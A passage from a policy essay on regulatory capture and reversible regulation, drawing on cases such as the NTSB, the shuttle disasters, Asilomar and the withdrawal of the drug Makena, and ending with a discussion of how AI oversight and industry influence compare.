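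The board's position has become less secure. The White House removed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 and another, Todd Inman, in March 2026. The vice chairman, Michael Graham, announced that he would retire on October 2, little more than three months after the Senate had confirmed him for a new term. His departure would leave three members, the minimum the board needs to act, unless a replacement arrived first (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*). Brown sued, but a judge upheld his firing and rejected his claim of racial discrimination (Moore, 2026, *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim*). By law, members can be dismissed only for cause, but this protection is unlikely to survive the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. One more vacancy could stop the board from adopting reports, though its staff could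 continue collecting evidence.

### NASA, Challenger and Columbia

NASA's loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows what can happen when an organization checks its own work. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and they had no experience with launches below 53°F. NASA officials challenged their reasoning, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle launched at 36°F, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

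A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion the night before the 1986 Challenger launch. At the center responsible for the boosters, those staff reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. The commission recommended a separate safety office that answered directly to the head of NASA, and the agency set one up that year.

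In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded, after years of studying the records, that nobody had broken the rules. Engineers and managers followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks, and step by step this led them to a decision that outsiders found incredible. The seals were not supposed to suffer any damage in flight, but hot gas eroded one on the shuttle's second mission, in 1981. Engineers calculated that a seal could lose much more material and still work. After that, they compared each new case of damage with what they had already accepted, instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

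The error was harder to see because the shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last flight without losing a crew. Even if the chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 25, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

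On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The shuttle's design requirements didn't allow any foam to hit it, but foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with pictures, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers turned them down.

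The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the organizational causes of the Challenger disaster had persisted. NASA had created the safety office that the Rogers Commission recommended, but the shuttle program still paid for most of its safety staff, and the office couldn't stop a flight on its own authority. Managers were also trying to meet a fixed date for completing part of the International Space Station. During Columbia's flight, engineers had to prove that the foam that hit the shuttle had done damage before anyone would look for it. In a safety review, the people who want to continue should have to prove that continuing is safe.

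The board asked NASA to create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would have to approve every exception to the safety requirements. The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, with no further deaths. That is encouraging but weak evidence. The program had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two thirds.

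NASA and the FAA both had data that should have worried them. Outside investigators who had not approved the earlier flights recognized the danger in both cases, but they arrived only after a disaster. The NTSB and accident boards do little about dangers that haven't yet killed anyone.

### Giving outsiders the regulator's information

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an outside group permanently monitor the regulator. Under what they called "tripartism", a public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organization, would get all the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same right as the regulator to take a firm to court.

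Their argument starts from a game between a firm and an agency. The firm can comply or evade. The agency can be flexible, overlooking small faults in a firm that is trying to comply, or strict, punishing every fault it finds. In this illustration, the first number in each cell is the firm's payoff and the second is the agency's.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
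| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they meet only once, the firm does better by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency does better by being strict. Both end up with 1, although both could have had 3. If they expect to keep meeting, each can reward the other's cooperation and punish its absence. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the firm gives to each next meeting compared with the present one. Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Evading once, and facing a strict agency ever after, is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The firm complies if

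δ ≥ 1/2

so a firm that cares enough about the future will behave, and both sides avoid a costly fight.

However, long relationships and discretion also make it easier for the firm and the official to strike a corrupt bargain. The usual remedies, such as rotating inspectors or taking away their discretion, also prevent honest cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that a third party with the same information as the agency could solve this problem, because it could see whether the agency is being sensibly flexible or has stopped enforcing the law.

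In the earlier example of the utility, the firm gained $10 million if the official hid its true costs, and its best offer was worth $3 million to the official. Suppose a consumer group would discover and reverse the deal four times out of five. The firm's expected gain would fall to $2 million and its best offer to $600,000, which was the most the legislature could pay the official for honesty. The group could have this effect without catching anybody, as long as the firm believed that it could.

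The firm can capture the watcher as well. The American Pain Foundation, which described itself as a voice for patients, argued for wider access to opioids and got about 90% of its money in 2010 from drug and medical-device companies. It closed in 2012 as the Senate began to investigate. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the watcher's role, so that a firm would have to keep buying off newcomers. This works only if other groups exist and can afford to take part.

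A watcher may also be hostile to any compromise. If it sues every time the agency is flexible, the firm faces a strict agency whatever it does. In the table, the firm then gets 0 for complying and 1 for evading, so it evades. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that a zealous group could ruin cooperation this way, and hoped that taking part in negotiations would make groups more responsible. Hostility can also come from the other side. The gun lobby watches the ATF very closely to limit what the agency does.

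The nearest thing to a test comes from American coal mines. A 1977 federal law lets miners' representatives accompany government inspectors, and unions have the staff and job protection to use that right. Alison Morantz studied underground mines from 1993 to 2010 and found that unionized mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries than comparable non-union mines. Unions also improve safety in other ways, so the inspections don't explain the whole difference. There is less dramatic evidence from insurance, where Daniel Schwarcz examined state programs that give consumers a voice in regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014) report in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* that he found considerable potential in several programs, and that his conditions for success include a clear common purpose among the representatives and enough expertise to be taken seriously. Miners easily meet both conditions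 because they know the mine and their own lives are at risk in it.

### Comments and courts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, most American regulators must usually publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and explain their final decision. Scholars disagree about who benefits from this process.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that politicians designed such procedures to control officials. A legislature can't follow thousands of decisions, and reversing a finished rule is hard. If an agency has to announce its plans and wait, the groups that backed the original law can warn their allies in Congress before the rule is final. Legislators can also bias decisions in advance by choosing who must be consulted and who has to prove what. On this view, procedure prevents an agency from being captured by a new group, but it also protects whichever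 groups were powerful when the law passed.

Steven Croley (2008) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a set of case studies. He argued that standard procedures help the weaker side most. Industry and Congress have lobbyists and staff, so they would learn of an agency's plans even without formal notice, while newspapers, small campaign groups and the public would not. An agency that can point to a public record also has more freedom to resist legislators.

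Both accounts depend on who participates. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues examined 90 rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry sent about 81% of the comments and public-interest groups about 4%. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had contacted it about 170 times as often as public-interest groups had. The procedure hardly makes participation equal, though Croley may be right that weak groups would do even worse without it. Susan Webb Yackee found that business comments influenced transportation rules between 2002 and 2005, though comments from state and local officials could offset that influence. She took this pattern as evidence of capture, but Wallach objects that it would look the same if businesses simply had better arguments.

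A government can avoid the procedure for making rules by striking bargains instead. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health-law institute at Harvard, discusses agreements in which a drug company accepts new prices, an insurer changes how it approves treatment, or a hospital stops offering a service. Patients and doctors take no part in the negotiations. More procedure might not help, because it also slows an agency that is trying to protect people. Bagenstos (2025), in *Science and Politics in Public Health Regulation*, prefers reforms that make scientific decisions more open to democratic scrutiny.

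Courts enforce these procedures. In 1981 the Reagan administration canceled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, an insurance company that had to pay for injuries, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had not properly explained its decision, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could reject the agency's reasons as inadequate without determining whether anyone had captured it. The transportation department issued a new rule the following year.

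Moss and Carpenter report that the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill wants more judicial review because it gives weak groups a hearing and because judges with lifetime jobs are harder to influence than regulators. But in *Courts and Regulatory Capture*, Magill (2014) admits that courts are "purely reactive" and look at only a "tiny slice" of what agencies do. Courts can act only when someone sues, and that person needs money and an injury the court recognizes.

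Courts are weakest at checking lax enforcement, which is probably where capture is most common. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. An industry can sue to have a strict rule struck down, but people who want an agency to inspect more usually can't sue to make it do so. In 2024 the Court also stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, which makes it easier to challenge both new rules and rules that weaken old ones. It's too early to know who will gain more. Shapira's *Do Courts Have a Pro-Business Bias?* argues that the existing evidence is insufficient to show whether judges favor business in general.

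### Designed or grown

The FDA in 1960, the CDC in its aspirin research, and the NTSB all had staff who could judge the evidence for themselves. Outsiders would also notice their mistakes, because birth defects and plane crashes are visible, and doctors, journalists and rival companies could check what officials had said. Where those outsiders were missing or wanted something else, as with OxyContin, the same kind of experts did much worse. NASA had some of the best engineers in the world, but few people outside the shuttle program could see the damaged seals.

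Legislators can design some of what keeps a regulator effective. They can order an agency to publish its data, require a regulator to respond publicly to recommendations, pay safety staff from a separate budget, and give injured people a right to sue. The rest takes time to develop. Congress designed the NTSB's independence, but the board inherited its investigators and their methods. When it opened, its first 185 employees came from an accident bureau that had existed since 1940, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

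Congress modeled the Chemical Safety Board on the NTSB in 1990, but it didn't open until 1998. It has done excellent work, including its investigation of BP's Texas City refinery, despite having only a few dozen staff, long vacancies on its board and repeated internal disputes. Presidents have proposed closing it several times, most recently in 2025. The NTSB may have more support largely because almost every member of Congress flies regularly, while very few live beside a chemical plant.

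A legislature could still improve a new regulator's chances of being effective by giving it frequent cases with results that outsiders can check, rather than having it wait for a rare disaster. The NTSB adopted more than 1,200 investigative reports in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, which gives its staff constant practice and its critics many chances to find mistakes. An agency overseeing something new would have neither at first, and it would have to make some of its most important decisions before it had earned trust.

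## Keeping decisions reversible

A regulator of something new has to decide before it knows much, so some of its early decisions will be wrong. The damage depends on whether anyone can undo them. In the 1970s economists worked out how much the ability to undo a decision is worth. Scientists and legislators have tried to keep decisions reversible by pausing an activity, approving it on conditions, or giving a law an end date.

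### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. Building on the land destroys the wilderness for good, but it can still be developed later if it is left alone now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the simplest version of the analysis, which has two periods and a decision-maker who learns the value of building and of preserving at the start of the second.

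Take a project that pays 10 now and later brings either a gain of 50 or a loss of 60, with equal chance. Building now is worth

10 + ½(50) + ½(−60) = 5

so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. A government that waits gives up the 10, but it can then build only if the news is good:

½(50) + ½(0) = 25

Waiting is worth 20 more than building now. That 20 is the project's quasi-option value, as defined in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. Even a government indifferent to risk would gain by waiting, because it would avoid the loss of 60.

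Waiting helps only if the government learns something in the meantime. If it learned nothing, it would never build, because the second period alone is worth −5 on average, and it would miss the 5 it could expect from building now. If a study predicts the outcome correctly three times in four, waiting is worth 11.25, but if the study is right less than about 64% of the time, building now is better. Waiting also gives up the project's immediate return. If that return were more than 30 instead of 10, building at once would be better even than waiting for perfect information.

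Now suppose the government can build, see what happens, and dismantle the project at a cost of c if the news is bad. Building now is then worth

10 + ½(50) − ½c = 35 − c/2

This beats waiting when c is below 20. If c is 10, for example, building now is worth 30, because the public gets the early benefit and avoids most of the loss. If c is above 60, undoing the project costs more than keeping it, and the value of building now falls back to 5.

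It is less clear how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting to learn was more than 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. Economists have also argued over whether the theory still holds when investors can invest any amount instead of all or nothing. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) concluded that it usually does.

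### Why undoing gets more expensive

Undoing something usually gets harder while people are still finding out whether they need to. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

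Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning, and in 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee chosen by the surgeon general investigated. The committee, which had only a few months, found no good grounds for a ban but warned that slower harm might appear later. Sales resumed in 1926. By the 1970s the evidence of harm was much stronger, but most of the country's cars ran on leaded gasoline. The United States did not finish removing lead from gasoline for ordinary cars until 1996.

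Money already spent makes a project harder to stop, even for an honest regulator. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion to build, will earn $7 billion more than it costs to run, and turns out to do $4 billion of harm. A regulator who knew this in advance would refuse permission, because the plant would produce a net loss of $2 billion. Once the plant exists, the $5 billion is gone either way and running it brings a net gain of $3 billion, so the same regulator should let it run.

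Users also come to depend on a technology. Drivers in the 1970s owned engines designed for leaded fuel, and refiners had built their plants to supply it. People who profit from a technology are another obstacle. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct control, as one would expect from Stigler's logic of concentrated interests.

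In the earlier example, c is the cost of undoing the project on the day the bad news arrives. Suppose it is 10 in the first year and doubles every year. Building now is worth 30 if the truth comes out in the first year, 25 in the second, which is no better than waiting, and 15 in the third. A regulator can therefore make a technology safer to allow by learning faster or by slowing the growth of c.

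Governments can sometimes control a technology long after its introduction. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, for about half a century when governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. But chemical companies could develop substitutes, and the largest producer came to support the agreement. Collingridge advised putting less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into making decisions that people can correct later.

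### A pause that scientists imposed on themselves

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object that the combined DNA might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Scientists were learning to make recombinant DNA by cutting and joining DNA from different species, and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. In July 1974 Berg and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until they could be discussed at a conference.

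About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, from February 24 to 27, 1975. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a hurried ending in which the organizers spent the last night writing a statement that recombinant DNA research should resume with safeguards, and Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Only four or five people voted against it. The next day, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories it supported. Full guidelines followed in June 1976.

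The pause taught scientists very little about the danger because, as Fredrickson points out, they had ruled out the experiments needed to assess it. But it gave them time to agree on a cautious way of learning. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* reports that the conference decided containment should be part of an experiment's design and should match the estimated risk. Some containment was physical, such as sealed laboratories, and some was biological. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, for example, bred a weakened strain of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. If it escaped, it would probably die before anyone had to act, so c was close to zero.

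Researchers could then test the danger directly. In the late 1970s, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory. They found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978, then quickly relaxed them further in the early 1980s. The whole episode probably delayed research by at most two or three years.

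Even so, loosening the rules was harder than adopting them. The 1976 guidelines seem to have had no clear procedure for revision, so a proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. Public alarm had also grown. Towns, states and Congress debated bills to restrict the research, and opponents asked courts to stop it.

The advisory committee long outlasted the original fear. In the 1980s it began reviewing gene therapy, which puts new genes into patients. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014), the NIH's director proposed abolishing the committee in 1996. The next year it lost its power to approve trials, leaving the FDA as the only agency that could. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial, and investigators found several failures of oversight. The NIH responded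 by having the committee review trials earlier. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and turned the committee into a panel on new technologies. So the NIH reduced this oversight as experience accumulated and partly restored it after a death, which is roughly what a reversible rule should allow.

Asilomar's critics mostly object to its reputation as a model. According to one critique, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, the meeting's real legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. The scientists chose who came and what they discussed. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as terrified of creating a disease by accident. They gave much less attention to people who might do so on purpose, or to what would happen once companies could make money from gene splicing. A Soviet delegate told the closing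 session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community, while his government was secretly expanding its biological weapons program. Stanford University had already applied for a patent on a basic gene-splicing method in November 1974, during the pause.

The conditions were also unusually favorable. Only a few dozen laboratories could do the work, most of the American ones depended on a single funder, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Some scientists still objected to such caution. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would slow cancer research and said scientists should accept some risk. A similar pause would be much harder to arrange among companies competing to sell a product.

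### Approving a drug on condition

The FDA normally requires evidence that a drug helps patients. Under accelerated approval, which it introduced in 1992 after pressure from AIDS activists, a company can start selling a drug for a serious condition on weaker evidence, such as a change in a laboratory measurement that probably predicts a benefit. The company must then run another trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Patients get the drug early, and the FDA is supposed to be able to reverse its decision easily.

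Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. That trial was neither large enough nor designed to show whether the babies were healthier. A second trial, with more than 1,700 women, nearly four times as many as the first, found no significant effect on early births or the babies' health.

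| Event | Date | Time since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA approves Makena | February 2011 | |
| Second trial fails | March 2019 | 8 years |
| FDA's drug center proposes withdrawal | October 2020 | 19 months |
| FDA grants the company a hearing | August 2021 | 10 months |
| Hearing takes place | October 2022 | 14 months |
| FDA withdraws approval | April 2023 | 6 months |

The trial took most of the time, partly because the FDA had allowed early sales. American doctors were already prescribing the hormone, so few pregnant women in the United States wanted to risk getting a placebo, and the company recruited mainly in Russia and Ukraine. This allowed Covis, which later bought the drug, to dispute the results by arguing that the trial had studied women at lower risk than Makena's American patients. FDA scientists looked for any group of women that had benefited and found none.

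After the trial failed, the FDA still needed four years to remove the drug, Makena. The company had a right to a hearing, and *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes a year of preparation for it, including disputes over documents and the choice of experts. At the hearing, both sides accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and the expert panel agreed, 15 to 0. On whether the evidence showed that Makena reduced early births, 13 members voted no, one voted yes and one abstained.

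Covis had grounds to defend Makena, since the first trial had been positive and the FDA had approved no other drug for this purpose. But Covis could also keep selling the drug for as long as the dispute lasted. Fortune (2023) reports that the company repeatedly tried to keep Makena on the market while it did more studies. When the FDA withdrew approval, its commissioner, Robert Califf, called the lack of any effective treatment "tragic" but said a drug without a favorable balance of benefits and risks should not be approved, according to the FDA.

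The FDA can move faster. In December 2010 it proposed ending its accelerated approval of the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer, and it ended the approval 11 months later. But RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reported in 2023 that confirmatory trials were often late and that the FDA had largely relied on companies to withdraw failed drugs voluntarily. In December 2022, too late for Makena, Congress simplified the withdrawal process and let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug.

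Another remedy is to make decisions expire unless regulators renew them. The European Union, for example, grants conditional drug approvals for one year at a time. But these approvals can still be hard to end. In 2014 the European Commission conditionally approved Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The Commission's scientific advisers recommended against another renewal in September 2023. The company appealed, families campaigned to keep the drug, and the Commission asked the advisers to look again. The approval ended in March 2025, more than ten years after it began.

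### Laws that end unless someone renews them

Legislators use the same idea when they add a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless they renew it. The results vary widely.

| Law | Planned duration | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | 6 months | Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001 |
| US independent counsel law, 1978 | 5 years | Congress renewed it twice, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it end in 1999 |
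| US research tax credit, 1981 | 4½ years | Congress extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent in 2015 |
| US assault weapons ban, 1994 | 10 years | It ended in 2004 |
| US Patriot Act surveillance powers, 2001 | 4 years | Congress made 14 of 16 permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | 2 years | Most of the temporary powers had ended by March 2022 |

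These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often temporary laws become permanent. But organized support seems to matter a great deal. Companies that used the research tax credit lobbied for every extension. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax breaks also suit politicians, who can ask for campaign contributions each time one is about to expire.

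The independent counsel law had no such support. Congress passed it after Watergate so that a prosecutor not chosen by the president could investigate senior officials. Many Republicans turned against it after the investigation of the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and many Democrats after Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. Some of the criticism was fair, since a counsel had almost no limits on time or money. But because of the sunset clause, this form of oversight would end unless the two parties it threatened voted to renew it.

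An expiry date is a weak limit on a power if the person who holds the power can renew it alone. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents extended it every year through 2025.

American states have tried sunset clauses on whole agencies. Colorado began in 1976, and about three dozen states had copied it by the early 1980s. Legislatures mostly abolished minor boards, and several states later gave up the reviews that the clauses required because they took so much work.

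### Which decisions should be easy to reverse

Measures that make bad rules easier to repeal also do so for good ones. Suppose a legislature has 70 good rules and 30 bad ones, and a sunset review removes 14 of the good rules (20%) and 18 of the bad ones (60%). If the benefit of a good rule equals the harm of a bad one, the review helps a little. But if the benefit is twice the harm, as it may well be for a rule that prevents a rare disaster, the review does more harm than good.

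Legislators can partly avoid this problem by putting the expiry date on a company's permission to operate rather than on the agency that oversees it. When a license expires, the company has to justify a new one, which companies do well because they know the date and can afford lawyers. When a safety agency expires, the public has to organize to save it, and Stigler's theory predicts that it usually won't. The American offshore arrangement was nearly the reverse, since an oil lease can last as long as the well produces, while an interior secretary could recombine the leasing and safety agencies with a four-page order.

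Having a permanent agency oversee temporary licenses also carries risks. Firms may not invest if they could lose a license every few years, and the agency may refuse renewals because it gets no credit for what it allows. A legislature can reduce both risks by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a refusal. It can also require regular public reviews of the agency without making the agency's survival depend on them.

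### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They start from four assumptions:

- within ten years, AI may bring a change at least as large as the industrial revolution;
- nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them;
- a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight;
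- governments will need years to build the ability to provide it.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well if they have to. This means requiring companies to report what they know, protecting employees who warn of danger, testing models, hiring experts and helping companies guard against theft. They would spend almost without limit on these measures. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, the other 5% would easily justify its cost.

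Winter and Bullock argue against early rules because rules are hard to undo. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind one of the best systems then available. Changing the bill's threshold would have taken a new law. Winter and Bullock apply the same argument to deregulation. In 2025 the US Senate rejected, by 99 votes to 1, a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Because Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, Winter and Bullock think such a ban would probably have lasted, with no federal rules to replace the state ones.

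However, delaying regulation differs from the waiting that Arrow and Fisher had in mind. A landowner who waits leaves the forest standing, but companies keep building AI while a government waits to regulate it. In the earlier example, this means somebody has already built the project, and it is worth 35 − c/2 to the public if the government can undo it. If preparation lowers c from 40 to 10, the project's value doubles from 15 to 30, which is a good reason to prepare but not to delay the rules themselves.

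Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser make a related objection in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They compare waiting for AI's problems to become clear with letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision", they write, because society develops around the technology in the meantime. They would act now and revise the rules often, although they admit that rules tend to persist even when new evidence supports changing them. Climate policy has the same difficulty. The OECD notes that a government that delays may avoid spending money it can never recover, but may also allow warming it can never reverse.

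Winter and Bullock accept that the best moment to act may pass before a government is ready, so they want to start preparing now. But they argue that strict rules do irreversible harm too. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution by keeping dirtier sources of energy in use. They don't claim to know whether AI's benefits will outweigh its risks, and rely on what they call a rough heuristic, that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that the proposal won't go far enough for people who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm.

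The disagreement depends largely on how much harm people can still undo once they notice it. Preparation can do little about some decisions, such as a company releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to copy. Where reversal is possible, it can still be slow. The FDA had experts, legal authority and evidence from a failed trial, yet it took four years to withdraw the drug Makena. An AI regulator with excellent staff could be just as slow if it had to win a similar argument with each company.

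Winter and Bullock mention one device that might help, a rule written in advance that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test of dangerous ability. It deserves a more central place in their plan. Legislators could agree on the trigger before companies had products to defend, and nobody would have to restart the argument when the evidence arrived. A company might avoid running the test that triggers the rule, so someone else would have to run it.

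Winter and Bullock would also let agencies, instead of legislatures, define which AI models the law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster. But an agency can also loosen a definition faster. They rely on Congress and the White House to restrain regulators who use their powers too eagerly. However, the White House could also stop a regulator from acting at all, and since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission in June 2026, few American agencies can refuse its orders.

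## How AI oversight measures up

No American law assigns an agency to license and inspect AI companies the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors. As of December 2026, oversight comes from several weaker bodies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that companies agree to share. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force collects pledges from large developers. Non-profit evaluators examine some companies' work by invitation, and the companies have their own boards and safety policies. The European Union has an AI law and an office to enforce it.

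### What researchers have found about capture

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued how AI companies influence the rules that bind them. They defined 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research and threatening governments with economic harm, and marked every mechanism they found in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from their own collection. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods around international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

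Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories, and the revolving door appeared in 24% compared with 5%. The researchers chose their own articles because they concerned capture, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news. But news is a poor measure of lobbying, because much of it happens in private. The labels are also uncertain. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35.

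Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their definition is much wider than Carpenter and Moss's, and two of the most common mechanisms they found were disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. A company that breaks copyright law may do real harm, but it isn't influencing regulation by doing so. The individual cases are more useful than the totals. Cédric O, for example, was France's minister for digital affairs and later became an adviser to the French AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it. In four of the ten revolving-door cases, all in the United States or Britain, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

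*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) directly tested one possible route to capture. Wendy Wagner's idea of information capture suggests that companies flood agencies with technical material, in which case their public comments should be full of references. The study extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information from American agencies, excluding very short comments. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

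Businesses wrote about 27% of the comments, far below industry's 81% in Wagner's study of air pollution rules, though the 27% excludes trade associations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators. That seems right, but the finding is narrow because a count of citations can't show which comments changed an official's mind. A company whose executives can meet the president also has less need of written comments.

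### Too much regulation or too little

Critics accuse AI companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out and of trying to weaken the rules that bind them. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson makes the first accusation, using Stigler's logic of concentrated interests to argue that the biggest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would rely instead on general laws against fraud and negligence, which judges can apply to any technology. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) raises the same concern about safety rules, which a powerful company could use to enrich itself.

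In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among its most important customers and that the California law it had supported, SB 53, spared smaller companies. The law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This answers much of the charge, because rules that fall mainly on the largest firms do little to keep small ones out, but not all of it. Anthropic already did much of what the law requires, so complying may cost it less than a rival of similar size.

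The best recent test of the corrosive claim is President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary system for showing powerful models to the government before release. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. According to PPC Land, an adviser who followed the order said that Trump had planned to sign the draft but delayed after objections from the industry and from Sacks, who had by then left the White House. The signed order allows up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had wanted 14.

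The episode seems to meet two of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements: a shift towards what the industry wanted, and deliberate industry action that plausibly caused it. The third, an account of the public interest, is missing. A critic would have to show that evaluators need more than 30 days to find what matters and that the extra delay would be justified. Until then, the episode is good evidence of industry influence but weak evidence of capture.

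Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order. When companies oppose rules, they usually argue that regulation would slow innovation, or that fifty different state laws would help China catch up. Birhane and colleagues found the innovation argument in 16 of their 100 articles and treat it as a rationalization for capture. But an argument that suits a company can still be correct. Winter and Bullock, who are not lobbyists, also worry about rules that become outdated within months.

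### Overseers that also promote

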